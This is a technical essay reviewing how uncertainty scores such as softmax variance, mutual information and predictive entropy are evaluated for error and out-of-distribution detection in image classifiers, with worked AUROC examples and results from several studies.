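Neither arrangement is ideal for someone who wants to know whether to trust a prediction. Suppose the classifier gets 80% of the corrupted images right. The user wants an uncertainty score that is high for the 20% it gets wrong and as low for the rest as for correct predictions on clean images. But with the corrupted images as positive cases, such a score has an AUROC of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. To reach 0.90 on the same images, a score would have to rank the correctly classified corrupted images above clean ones in at least 87.5%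 of pairs, and so would raise many more false alarms.

A fairer test would split the corrupted images by whether the classifier labelled them correctly, then measure how well the uncertainty score separates the two groups. Detecting the corruption can also be useful, since a blurred picture may mean that a camera needs cleaning. But a tester with that goal should state it, because a high AUROC for detecting corruption doesn't mean that the flagged predictions were wrong.

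### Clues from how the images were made

A score can also separate two datasets by features unrelated to their classes. Tiny ImageNet pictures are 64 pixels wide, so a tester has to shrink them for a CIFAR network, which may leave them sharper or smoother than CIFAR images. Datasets also differ in cropping, compression and camera. Any of these differences could make the sampled predictions disagree, which would raise the AUROC even if the score could not detect new classes.

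In one experiment, Wilson and colleagues (2025) repeated a test designed by Miani and colleagues that uses rotated copies of ID images as OOD inputs, so the two sets differ only in orientation. They trained a one-layer network on MNIST and LeNet, a small image network, on FashionMNIST. The score is the variance of the logits, summed over the classes. The rotations range from 15 to 180 degrees in steps of 15, and the reported AUROC is an average over these angles.

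| Training data | OOD images | Miani and colleagues' method | Linearised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.42 | 0.79 |
| MNIST | Rotated MNIST | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| FashionMNIST | Rotated FashionMNIST | 0.74 | 0.91 |

With linearised sampling, the AUROC was 0.91 for rotated clothing and 0.95 for digits. Rotating a shirt does not change its class, so a change in appearance alone was enough for a high AUROC. Some of the 0.95 could likewise come from the unusual shapes and positions of the digits' strokes, regardless of their class. Rotation is a much cruder change than shrinking a picture, so the experiment does not show how much ordinary processing contributes.

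A tester can check this by processing ID test images in the same way as the OOD images, then measuring the AUROC between the processed and original ID images. A value near 0.5 would mean that the uncertainty score barely separates the two sets.

The averages over angles are also hard to interpret, because the premise that no correct prediction is possible holds for only some of the rotated images. People can easily read a digit turned by 15 degrees, and a classifier may be able to as well. A 6 turned by 180 degrees becomes a 9, while a 0 or an 8 hardly changes.

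The table also shows that testing on one pair of datasets can mislead. The two methods look almost equal, at 0.94 and 0.95, when the network has learned FashionMNIST and the unfamiliar images come from MNIST. On the other four tests, linearised sampling leads by between 0.15 and 0.41. When the network has learned MNIST instead, Miani and colleagues' method even gives the unfamiliar clothing image a lower uncertainty score than the digit in 74% of image pairs.

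### ID datasets without ambiguity

Predictive entropy did about as well as MI in the CIFAR-10 results above, even though it combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and so should confuse ambiguous familiar inputs with unfamiliar ones. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that standard benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR-10 are so carefully curated that they contain little ambiguity, which hides this weakness.

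Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, so an unfamiliar input with high mutual information also has high predictive entropy. On a clean in-distribution dataset, nearly every familiar input has a predictive entropy close to zero, so predictive entropy alone is enough to separate these unfamiliar inputs from the familiar ones.

Mukhoti and colleagues made Dirty-MNIST to expose this problem. It adds ambiguous digits, which have several plausible labels, to MNIST. They trained single networks on it and used FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, as the OOD dataset. Softmax entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but the clothing images had entropies ranging from low to high. The same clothing image could also have low entropy in one network and high entropy in another trained on the same data. In a toy problem with an ensemble of five networks, predictive entropy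 was high for both ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs, whereas MI was high only for unfamiliar ones.

AUROC can change with the choice of datasets. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 clear digits correctly, with predictive entropy near zero, and is then given photographs of shoes. If its sampled predictions for each shoe split evenly between a confident 4 and a confident 9, predictive entropy and MI are both 0.693. Both scores rank every shoe above every digit, so both have an AUROC of 1.

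We now add 1,000 ambiguous marks between a 4 and a 9 to the familiar inputs. Their predictive entropy is also 0.693, but their MI is zero. VARROC-OOD leaves out the 500 that the classifier gets wrong and keeps the other 500. Each shoe now has higher predictive entropy than 1,000 familiar inputs and ties with 500, so the AUROC of predictive entropy falls to (1,000 + 250) / 1,500 = 0.83. If eight samples in ten predicted the 4 for every shoe, each shoe's predictive entropy would be 0.50, below that of the ambiguous marks, and the AUROC would be 0.67. The AUROC of MI would stay at 1 in both cases.

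The size of the effect depends on how many ambiguous inputs the tester adds. Dirty-MNIST shows that the weakness exists, but its mix of clear and ambiguous digits is a design choice, as is MNIST's use of mostly clear digits. Mukhoti and colleagues say that ambiguous data are common in driving and medical diagnosis. In those fields, a tie between predictive entropy and MI on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the two scores are interchangeable.

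### Tuning on the test data

Most methods have settings to choose, such as a learning rate or the size of the random shift in the weights. If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the highest AUROC on the OOD test images, the reported AUROC will be too high. Zhang and colleagues name several earlier studies that chose settings using test images.

Part of the inflation comes from chance. If 20 settings are equally good and each measured AUROC has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.005, the highest of the 20 will be about 0.009 too high on average. The effect is smaller here because all the settings share the same test images, so their errors are partly the same.

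The larger risk is that the chosen setting suits only one OOD dataset. A setting that makes the sampled predictions differ on house numbers may not do the same on unfamiliar animals. In real use, nobody knows beforehand which unfamiliar inputs will arrive, so an AUROC measured on the same pair of datasets used for tuning reflects an advantage the user won't have.

Zhang and colleagues set aside separate images for tuning. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they use 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 categories that do not appear in the OOD test data. For ImageNet, they use 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. This prevents tuning on the test images, but other images from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O are part of the test data. A setting that responds to the look of either collection could still score better on that collection, which is a reason to check the other datasets too.

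Some methods also train on OOD images, which need to be chosen with the same care. In the first version of the benchmark, these images included classes from the OOD test data. Zhang and colleagues say this turned detection into ordinary classification, because the network could learn what the "unfamiliar" classes looked like.

Tuning for OOD detection can also make a method worse at something else. In an appendix to their 2025 paper, Wilson and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, then ran their linearised sampling with many learning rates, training lengths and sizes of the random shift. For each combination, they measured how closely the linear models fitted the training data, how well the mean prediction detected OOD images, and the calibration error on ID images. They averaged the results over five random starts.

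Looser fits seemed to improve OOD detection up to a point, but also to worsen calibration on ID images. Their explanation is that a linear model that has not fully returned to the training data keeps more of its random shift, so the samples differ more. They suggest two rules of thumb. The safer one is to choose the largest random shift for which the linear models still fit the training data better than the original network does. The other is to accept a moderately worse fit, which may improve the uncertainty scores but worsen calibration.

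The evidence is tentative because it comes from plots for one small network. The OOD scores were maximum softmax probability and entropy, so the result may not apply to softmax variance. The result still shows why the choice of tuning data matters. Someone who tuned only for OOD AUROC would tend to choose the looser fit, and a reader who saw only that AUROC would not know about its drawback.

In-distribution test data can also leak into tuning. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the 2025 paper set aside a sixth of the training data for validation, but for CIFAR-10 it validated on the test images. Any setting chosen with those images could make the CIFAR-10 results look slightly too good.

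### What a fair report states

A fair evaluation tests each ID dataset against several near and several far OOD datasets and gives the AUROC for each one. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' list would give six AUROCs. Group averages are a useful addition, and *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports separate near and far averages over three runs. But an average can hide a reversal like the one between CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The evaluation should also state whether it averages the AUROCs or pools the images. SSB-hard has about eight times as many images as NINCO, so a pooled result would mostly reflect SSB-hard.

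A reported AUROC should also come with the number of training runs and the spread between them, because the spread depends on the dataset. Mukhoti and colleagues also tested SNGP, a single network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process. Over 25 runs, its AUROC was 0.940 ± 0.013 on SVHN and 0.911 ± 0.0015 on CIFAR-100. The result varied more on SVHN, the easier dataset, where a single run could have put SNGP clearly above or below the ordinary network's 0.944. For their image tests, Wilson and colleagues (2026) give one value per method and dataset pair, with no spread, so small differences between their methods could come from variation between training runs.

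Readers also need to know which data the researchers used to choose the settings, which overlapping images they removed, and how they resized the rest. Adding OOD datasets takes little compute, even for deep ensembles, because the trained networks only have to make predictions for the new images. Repeating the training takes much more. The CIFAR-10 ensemble took nearly 48 hours to train, so five runs would take about ten days.

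## How the scores compare in published tests

In their 2026 image tests, Wilson and colleagues computed softmax variance and mutual information (MI) from the same sampled predictions. They write that the two scores "give similar results" in practice, which matches their results for error detection on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, however, MI has the higher AUROC for every method, often by a wide margin, and the choice of score changes which method looks best.

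### The networks and methods

The table covers eight combinations of network and dataset. LeNet and the larger ResNet9 were each trained on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and ResNet50 was trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and ImageNet. ResNet9 was 99.5% accurate on MNIST, while ResNet50 was 75% accurate on CIFAR-100. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so there were about 50 errors to detect on MNIST and 2,500 on CIFAR-100.

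Most of the ResNet tests compare seven sampling methods: full-network linearised sampling, last-layer linearised sampling, the deep ensemble, SWAG, MC dropout (with a dropout rate of 10%), last-layer Laplace and SMS-UBU. Last-layer Laplace applies the Laplace approximation only to the final layer, with a simplified covariance matrix. SMS-UBU follows the gradient of the loss with random noise added and collects the weights it passes through. Wilson and colleagues ran SMS-UBU once per dataset, drew 40 samples and discarded the first ten. On ImageNet they tested only the two linearised methods and MC dropout, because the others needed too much computation.

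The table below gives the ResNet results for error detection on FashionMNIST and for both tasks on CIFAR-100.

| Method | FashionMNIST errors, variance | FashionMNIST errors, MI | CIFAR-100 errors, variance | CIFAR-100 errors, MI | CIFAR-100 OOD, variance | CIFAR-100 OOD, MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-network sampling | 0.921 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.887 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.838 | 0.878 |
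| Deep ensemble | 0.925 | 0.924 | 0.783 | 0.843 | 0.797 | 0.891 |
| MC dropout | 0.919 | 0.918 | 0.811 | 0.825 | 0.820 | 0.833 |
| SWAG | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.631 | 0.813 | 0.632 | 0.897 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.910 | 0.909 | 0.704 | 0.842 | 0.679 | 0.876 |
| SMS-UBU | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.291 | 0.601 | 0.295 | 0.750 |

### Where variance and MI agree

For error detection on FashionMNIST with ResNet9, the AUROCs of softmax variance and mutual information differ by at most about 0.001. With LeNet, the largest difference is 0.013, for the deep ensemble, and variance usually scores slightly higher. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's AUROC is 0.920 with variance and 0.922 with mutual information, while MC dropout's is 0.907 with variance and 0.899 with mutual information.

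The scores also agree on MNIST, but those results are weak evidence about which method is better. On ResNet9, the deep ensemble has an AUROC of 0.991 using softmax variance, and SMS-UBU has 0.984. With only about 50 errors, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.011, which is larger than the 0.007 gap. Even if the two estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the gap would be only 1.3 times the standard error of the difference.

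### Where they disagree

On CIFAR-100, last-layer Laplace detects errors with an AUROC of 0.704 using softmax variance and 0.842 using mutual information. Sampling error cannot explain the gap of 0.138, which is about 17 times its standard error. With 2,500 errors and 7,500 correct predictions, that standard error would be about 0.008 even if the two estimates were independent.

MI beats variance even more consistently in OOD detection. Across the FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet tests with ResNets, MI has the higher AUROC in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception is MC dropout on CIFAR-10, where variance is higher by 0.003. Some of the gaps are large even with ten classes. For a ResNet9 trained on FashionMNIST, SMS-UBU's AUROC is 0.919 with variance, the lowest of the seven methods, and 0.999 with MI, the highest.

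On CIFAR-100, the ranking of methods also changes with the score used. In OOD detection, SWAG ranks sixth of seven by variance and first by MI, while MC dropout falls from second to sixth. An ensemble that took 47 hours to train ranks below MC dropout by variance but above it by MI.

The choice of score also changes which method does better in the paper's main comparison, between last-layer and full-network sampling. In OOD detection on CIFAR-100, last-layer sampling leads by 0.046 with variance as the score but trails by 0.008 with MI. On ImageNet, full-network sampling leads by 0.023 with variance (0.796 against 0.773), while last-layer sampling leads by 0.023 with MI (0.918 against 0.895). These reversals fit Wilson and colleagues' conclusion that neither method is consistently better, but they make it harder to say how large the difference is on any one dataset.

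When softmax variance is used to detect errors, last-layer sampling is on average about 1% better than full-network sampling across the eight combinations, but 7% better on CIFAR-100. With mutual information, the advantage on CIFAR-100 is only 1.7%.

### A possible reason: many classes

A simple model suggests why variance does worse when there are many classes. Suppose that every logit of every input varies independently between samples, always with the same small variance s². The amount of movement then carries no information, and any difference between inputs comes from the mean prediction. Let m be the mean probability of the predicted class. To leading order, its softmax variance is

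v ≈ s² · m² · [(1 − m)² + (sum of the squares of the other classes' mean probabilities)].

Putting the corresponding variance of each class into the weighted-sum approximation of MI gives

MI ≈ ½ · s² · (1 − p̄_1² − … − p̄_c²).

The table shows both for 100 classes, with the remaining probability split evenly among the other 99.

| Mean probability of predicted class | Softmax variance | MI |
|---|---|---|
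| 0.10 | 0.0082 s² | 0.49 s² |
| 0.30 | 0.045 s² | 0.45 s² |
| 0.50 | 0.063 s² | 0.37 s² |
| 0.90 | 0.0082 s² | 0.095 s² |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 s² | 0.010 s² |

MI falls steadily as the top probability rises. Variance rises until the top probability is about 0.5 and then falls, so predictions with top probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90 get the same variance. If errors tend to have lower top probabilities than correct predictions, MI ranks them as more uncertain, but variance ranks many of the least confident errors as less uncertain than correct predictions of medium confidence.

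How much this matters depends on how many predictions have a top probability below one half. A network that is 93.5% accurate on ten kinds of clothing should make few such predictions, while one that is 75% accurate on a hundred classes probably makes many. The model therefore fits the pattern in the table, but it is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues do not report how their mean probabilities are distributed, and real samples vary more for some inputs than for others. Plotting the variance against the mean probability for correct and incorrect predictions would test the model.

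This difficulty does not arise with two classes, because the predicted class always has a mean probability of at least one half. The model then gives v = 2s²m²(1 − m)² and MI = s²m(1 − m), which rank inputs identically.

In the paper's one language test, Wilson and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They measured how well softmax variance detected errors in five runs. Full-network sampling had an AUROC of 0.842 with a standard deviation of 0.015, and last-layer sampling had 0.823 with a standard deviation of 0.025. The difference is 1.5 times its standard error, and Wilson and colleagues report no statistical difference. With only five runs, though, the 95% interval for the difference is wide, from about 0.01 in favour of the last layer to 0.05 in favour of the full network. Last-layer sampling clearly saved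 computation, taking 16 minutes instead of two and a half hours and using 21 GB of memory instead of 71 GB.

### AUROCs at or below one half

Several entries in the table are so low that something other than the quality of the score must be affecting them. SMS-UBU on CIFAR-100 has an error-detection AUROC of 0.291 when scored by variance, so in 71% of pairs of one correct and one incorrect prediction, the correct one has the higher variance. MI raises the AUROC to 0.601, which is above 0.5 but still far below the other methods.

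Samples that scatter very widely could produce both numbers. For example, a classifier might draw ten samples for each of two photographs, with every sample putting all its probability on one class. For a photograph that it gets right, five samples choose the correct class and the other five each choose a different wrong one. The predicted class has a mean probability of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, the maximum for that mean. For a photograph that it gets wrong, two samples choose the same class and the other eight all choose different ones. The predicted class then has a mean probability of 0.2 and a variance of 0.16, again the maximum. Variance therefore ranks the correct prediction as more uncertain than the wrong one. MI ranks them in the right order, at 1.50 nats for the correct prediction and 2.16 for the wrong one.

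If SMS-UBU's samples scatter like this on most CIFAR-100 images, variance would mainly measure how many samples agree on the predicted class, rising as more agree. This is also an inference. The method worked well with ResNet9 on FashionMNIST, and Wilson and colleagues took its settings from the paper that introduced it, so those settings may not suit ResNet50. On CIFAR-10, SMS-UBU's error-detection AUROC is 0.561 with variance and 0.699 with MI, and on SVHN it is 0.514 and 0.636.

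SWAG fails to detect OOD inputs on CIFAR-10 with either score. Its AUROC is 0.325 with variance and 0.501 with MI, although on CIFAR-100 its AUROC with MI is the highest of any method. Wilson and colleagues ran SWAG at the network's own learning rate on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but at 100 times that rate elsewhere. ResNet50 was trained on CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.1, so SWAG's rate would have been 10, which could easily ruin a trained network. SWAG's log predictive density also suggests this, at −1.56 compared with about −0.24 for the two linearised methods (higher is better). The CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence about how SWAG performs with sensible settings.

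MC dropout on ImageNet has an AUROC of 0.500 by variance on both tasks. Tied scores are a likelier explanation than random ones. Random scores would also average 0.5, but on a test set of ImageNet's size they would typically be off by about 0.003, so getting 0.500 twice would be a coincidence. If the ten passes gave identical softmax vectors, perhaps because dropout was not active, every variance would be zero and every pair would tie. MI would also be zero in exact arithmetic, but it is computed by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, so rounding errors could produce the reported AUROCs of 0.512 and 0.534. MC dropout's log predictive density of −0.965 is almost the same as last-layer sampling's −0.963, as expected if its variances left the original network's predictions unchanged. A tester can check for this by counting the variances that are exactly zero.

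### MI against predictive entropy

Wilson and colleagues' table omits predictive entropy and maximum softmax probability, so it can show that MI ranks inputs better than variance does, but not whether either improves on a score computed from the mean prediction alone or from a single network. In other studies that made this comparison, MI often did worse.

The table gives the AUROCs that Malinin and Gales reported for MC dropout in 2018. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from many alphabets, and LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

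| Task | Maximum probability | Predictive entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on MNIST | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.969 |
| Errors on CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| MNIST against Omniglot | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN | 0.891 | 0.909 | 0.893 |
| CIFAR-10 against Tiny ImageNet | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.869 |

Measures of total uncertainty did best at detecting errors, as Malinin and Gales expected on theoretical grounds. The OOD results fit the theory less well. MI should have its advantage on unfamiliar images, but it had the highest AUROC only on MNIST, by 0.001, and was 0.069 below predictive entropy on the house numbers of SVHN. MC dropout did not help much either. On SVHN, the entropy of a single network without dropout had an AUROC of 0.908, slightly above the 0.906 for predictive entropy with MC dropout. Malinin and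 Gales took this as support for their warning that samples may not diverge on unfamiliar inputs.

They suspected that clean datasets were hiding MI's advantage, and tested this by adding strong random noise to the MNIST images during both training and testing. Many digits became hard to read, so familiar inputs now had high entropy too. Against Omniglot, the AUROC of predictive entropy fell to 0.584. MI fell from 0.993 to 0.791. That is a poor result, but it is 0.207 better than entropy and goes in the direction that the distinction between ambiguity and ignorance predicts. The same experiment included a Prior Network, whose output distribution over softmax vectors also has a mutual information. Its MI had an AUROC of only 0.223 on the noisy data, while the differential entropy of that distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, had 0.998. The formula for MI does not guarantee robustness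 to noise. It depends on whether the distribution behind it spreads out in the right places. (Prior Networks also see OOD examples during training, an advantage that MC dropout does not have.)

Deep ensembles bring the two scores closer together. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10, the scores nearly tied, with one slightly ahead when CIFAR-100 was the OOD dataset and the other when it was Tiny ImageNet. When they trained the ensemble on CIFAR-100, predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.830 against Tiny ImageNet and MI had 0.828. Both were higher than the 0.815 for a single network's entropy.

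### When the members are unsure

The gap is larger with bigger images. In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) tested the belief that disagreement within a deep ensemble is a sign of unfamiliar input. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-200, a selection of 200 ImageNet classes, and used nine out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. These ranged from Near-ImageNet-200, which contains similar classes from the rest of ImageNet, to frames from colonoscopy videos and images of random noise.

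| Score | Average over nine OOD datasets | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network | 0.860 | 0.782 | 0.896 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 0.882 | 0.797 | 0.911 |
| Average entropy of the members | 0.881 | 0.798 | 0.917 |
| MI | 0.835 | 0.779 | 0.820 |

Mutual information from an ensemble of five networks did worse on average than the entropy of a single network. On iNaturalist, mutual information had a false-positive rate of 90% at a true-positive rate of 95%, compared with 59% for the single network's entropy and 57% for the ensemble's predictive entropy.

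Xia and Bouganis attribute this to MI being high only when the members disagree confidently. If each member spreads its probability over many classes, their softmax vectors cannot be very far apart, even if their top classes differ.

Mutual information (MI) can be higher for a familiar photograph than for an unfamiliar one, as in this example with five ensemble members and ten classes. For a familiar but difficult photograph, three members give "wolf" a probability of 0.9 and "husky" 0.1, and the other two give the reverse. The mean prediction has an entropy of 0.68 nats, each member's prediction has 0.33, and MI is 0.36. For an unfamiliar photograph, each member gives 0.28 to a different class and 0.08 to each of the other nine. The mean prediction has an entropy of 2.28 nats and each member's has 2.17, so MI is only 0.11 despite the disagreement over the top class. MI therefore wrongly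 ranks the unfamiliar photograph as the more familiar one. Softmax variance does too, and by a wider margin, at 0.154 for the familiar photograph and 0.006 for the unfamiliar one. Predictive entropy ranks them correctly.

Plots of the two components supported this account. OOD images differed from familiar ones mainly in the average entropy of the ensemble members. Among images with similar average entropy, MI had a similar distribution for familiar and OOD images. Textures was a partial exception, with slightly higher MI, and predictive entropy did better than average entropy on that dataset. On iNaturalist, adding MI to average entropy to get predictive entropy lowered the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.911.

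The result was reversed on ImageNet-O, a dataset of OOD images chosen because a trained ResNet classified them with high confidence. Xia and Bouganis found that MI did best on these images. They suggest that the ensemble members are individually confident on such images and so have room to disagree. But selecting images for confident predictions also puts confidence-based scores at a disadvantage. The single network's entropy had an AUROC of only 0.765 on ImageNet-O, its lowest on any of the nine datasets. This result shows that disagreement can detect unfamiliar images that entropy misses, but it does not show that such images are common.

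Xia and Bouganis propose an explanation that does not depend on disagreement for why ensembles detect OOD inputs better than single networks. They suggest that each network's entropy acts as a separate detector, and that averaging the five detectors cancels some of their mistakes because they make them on different images. They support this with Jensen's inequality, which guarantees that the log loss of averaged probabilities is no worse than the average of the separate losses. This guarantee does not extend to AUROC, so the stronger evidence is the experimental result that the members' average entropy beat the typical single network on all the OOD datasets in the table above.

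It remains unclear when to expect a large gap. A high error rate doesn't seem to be enough to produce one. ImageNet-200 has more classes than CIFAR-10, and the networks make more mistakes on it, with an average error rate of 19%. Mukhoti and colleagues' single networks had a similar error rate on CIFAR-100, about 20%, but predictive entropy led MI by only 0.001 there. The CIFAR networks may stay more confident on unfamiliar images, which would leave the members of their ensemble more room to disagree. Comparing the members' average entropy across the two studies would help settle this.

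The sampling method matters too. Xia and Bouganis used the photographs that Huang and Li selected from iNaturalist in 2021 as OOD images, as did Wilson and colleagues. MI had an AUROC of 0.820 for the deep ensemble trained on 200 ImageNet classes and 0.918 for last-layer sampling from a network trained on all 1,000. The training data differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. The linearised last-layer samples all lie around the logits of one network. If their spread is similar for all images, the simple model above applies, and MI measures how flat the mean prediction is. It would then do well on iNaturalist for the same reason that entropy does. Reporting predictive entropy for the same samples would show how much MI adds.

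### Scores computed from the logits

One response to MI's weak results is to measure disagreement before the softmax. Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, takes the predicted class from the mean prediction and looks at that class's logit in each sample. Negative logits are replaced by a tiny positive number. With z_1, …, z_T for the resulting values, each sample gets a weight

η_t = z_t / (z_1 + … + z_T),

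and the disagreement score is

D = 1 / (η_1² + … + η_T²).

D equals T when all the logits are the same and falls towards 1 when one sample dominates, so a low value indicates disagreement. Raina also tests the entropy of the weights and the standard deviation of the logarithms of the logits.

The experiments used Bayesian networks that learn a separate Gaussian for each weight. They took 500 samples per image, whereas most of Wilson and colleagues' tests took ten. LeNet was trained on MNIST and ResNet34 on CIFAR-10. Each test compared 5,000 ID images with 5,000 OOD images.

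| ID dataset | OOD dataset | MI | Predictive entropy | Logit disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 0.960 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 0.973 | 0.973 | 0.978 |
| MNIST | notMNIST (typeface letters) | 0.954 | 0.960 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.948 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.898 | 0.903 | 0.898 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.953 |
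| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 0.939 | 0.949 | 0.950 |

Logit disagreement has a higher AUROC than MI on seven of the eight pairs and ties on CIFAR-100. It is higher than predictive entropy on four pairs and lower on four, but several of those differences are no larger than the standard error, which is about 0.003 at most. MI is lower than predictive entropy on seven pairs and ties on KMNIST. The gap on Omniglot is 0.038, but MI was slightly ahead on the same pair of datasets in Malinin and Gales's test with MC dropout, so which score does better can depend on the sampling method.

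The improvement over MI is larger when the user can tolerate few false alarms. With a threshold that flags 5% of the CIFAR-10 images, MI misses 34% of the SVHN images, predictive entropy misses 22% and logit disagreement misses 16%. Raina observes that a few familiar images get very high MI values, which pushes the threshold up.

The name "disagreement" is only partly accurate. Substituting the weights into the formula gives

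D = T / (1 + variance of the z_t / (mean of the z_t)²).

The score therefore depends on how large the spread is relative to the average logit. Suppose the logits for two images both have a standard deviation of 2, but their average is 20 for the first image and 10 for the second. The relative spread is twice as large for the second image, so it ranks as more uncertain. When the spread is small, the entropy of the weights and the standard deviation of the log-logits depend on this same ratio, which is why Raina's three scores have almost identical AUROCs, such as 0.953 for all three on Places365.

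Some of the gain over MI may therefore come from the size of the logit, which can be computed from a single network. Raina cites earlier work in which the maximum logit of one network detected OOD images better than its maximum softmax probability. Adding the average maximum logit to the comparison would show how much of the gain comes from logit size. The CIFAR-10 results also depend on Raina's decision, after training, to multiply the standard deviations of the final layer's weights by 100 so that the samples would vary more. Changing the spread of the logits can change how inputs rank by MI.

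Wilson and colleagues compared logit variance and softmax variance only by eye. They trained a one-layer network on three clusters of points in a plane and plotted both variances over the surrounding area. Both linearised methods gave low variance near the clusters and higher variance further away, before and after the softmax. The researchers chose the size of the random shift to make this pattern visible, and rescaled every plot to run from 0 to 1. The plots show that the methods can produce the desired pattern, but not which variance is better for ranking photographs.

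Xia and Bouganis used the logits more simply, averaging the energy scores of the five networks without measuring disagreement. This method had the highest average AUROC in their study, 0.902, compared with 0.886 for the energy of a single network and 0.882 for the ensemble's predictive entropy. On Near-ImageNet-200, however, average energy had an AUROC of 0.776, below the 0.797 for predictive entropy. Similarly, in Raina's results, logit disagreement improved on MI for house numbers, scenes and textures, but not for CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble the training images.

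## Whether a high AUROC shows good epistemic uncertainty

Average energy does not measure disagreement, so its high AUROC in Xia and Bouganis's tests is no evidence that it captures epistemic uncertainty. But researchers often treat a high AUROC as such evidence when the score is MI or softmax variance. Hofman and colleagues say that OOD detection mostly serves as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The reasoning is that a classifier's epistemic uncertainty is high on inputs unlike its training data, so a score with a high OOD AUROC should measure it well.

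This conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. They imply that a good epistemic score is high on OOD inputs, but other scores can be high there too. For example, the entropy of a single network's predictions detected OOD inputs well in Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, although it doesn't measure disagreement between networks. A good epistemic score can also have a modest AUROC if the classifier has high epistemic uncertainty on many of the ID inputs.

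Whether the premises are true depends on what "ignorant" means. Regret gives the word a definition that a tester can sometimes check.

### Regret

Regret is the part of a predictor's expected loss at an input that exceeds the loss of the best possible predictor. Let π_k be the true probability of class k for the input, and q_k the probability that the classifier gives it. Under log loss, the classifier loses −ln q_k when the label is k, and its expected loss is

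H(π) + Σ_k π_k ln(π_k / q_k).

The entropy H(π) is the loss of a predictor that gives the true probabilities. It represents the aleatoric uncertainty, which no predictor can avoid. The sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from q, is the regret.

The regret depends on the loss. Under the Brier loss, a squared loss for probabilities, it is the sum of (q_k − π_k)² over the classes. Under 0/1 loss, which counts mistakes, it is the true probability of the most likely class minus the true probability of the predicted class. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a two-class model that predicts cat with probability 0.55 for an image whose true probability of being a cat is 0.9. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under the Brier loss. Under 0/1 loss it is zero, because the model still picks the most likely class.

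We don't know π for a new input, but we can treat each sampled prediction in turn as the truth and compute the regret of the mean prediction. Under log loss, the regret for sample t is the divergence of that sample from the mean prediction, and the average regret over the samples is MI. For example, the samples (0.99, 0.01) and (0.85, 0.15) have a mean of (0.92, 0.08). The regret of this mean prediction is 0.052 nats if the first sample is the truth and 0.027 nats if the second is. The average, 0.039 nats, is the MI.

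Under the Brier loss, the same calculation gives v_1 + … + v_c, the variance summed over all classes. The variance of the predicted class alone is the expected regret, under squared loss, of predicting only whether the label is that class. MI and softmax variance therefore both estimate regret, but under different losses.

The calculation assumes that the user receives the mean prediction. In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) sort uncertainty measures by which model makes the prediction and what is used in place of the unknown truth. Three options for each give nine measures, including MI. If the prediction comes from the original network instead of the mean, the expected log-loss regret is MI plus the divergence of the mean prediction from that network's output. In their tests of error detection, selective prediction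 and OOD detection, the best measure depended on the task and the sampling method.

A more serious condition is that the samples must represent the truth fairly. MI is the regret we would expect from the samples, and the actual regret can be far higher. Suppose ten networks all make the same prediction, giving the digit 4 a probability of 0.99, but the image is certainly a 9. MI is then zero, while the log-loss regret is at least 4.6 nats.

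Regret is also defined only for inputs that have a correct answer. A photograph of a shoe has no true distribution over the ten digits, so a digit classifier's regret on it is undefined. The same is true of images from the new classes in most OOD datasets. An OOD image of a known class does have a regret, but it may be close to zero. For example, if a classifier trained only on sharp photographs of dogs labels blurred ones as well as possible, it has no epistemic uncertainty about them in this sense.

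### The best possible OOD detector

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, gives the best score for OOD detection. Suppose an animal classifier was trained on one collection of photographs, and a tester uses another as the OOD dataset.

| Kind of photograph | Share of ID inputs | Share of OOD inputs | OOD share / ID share | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common species by day | 90% | 20% | 0.22 | 0 |
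| Rare species by day | 8% | 20% | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Any species by night | 2% | 60% | 30 | 0.1 |

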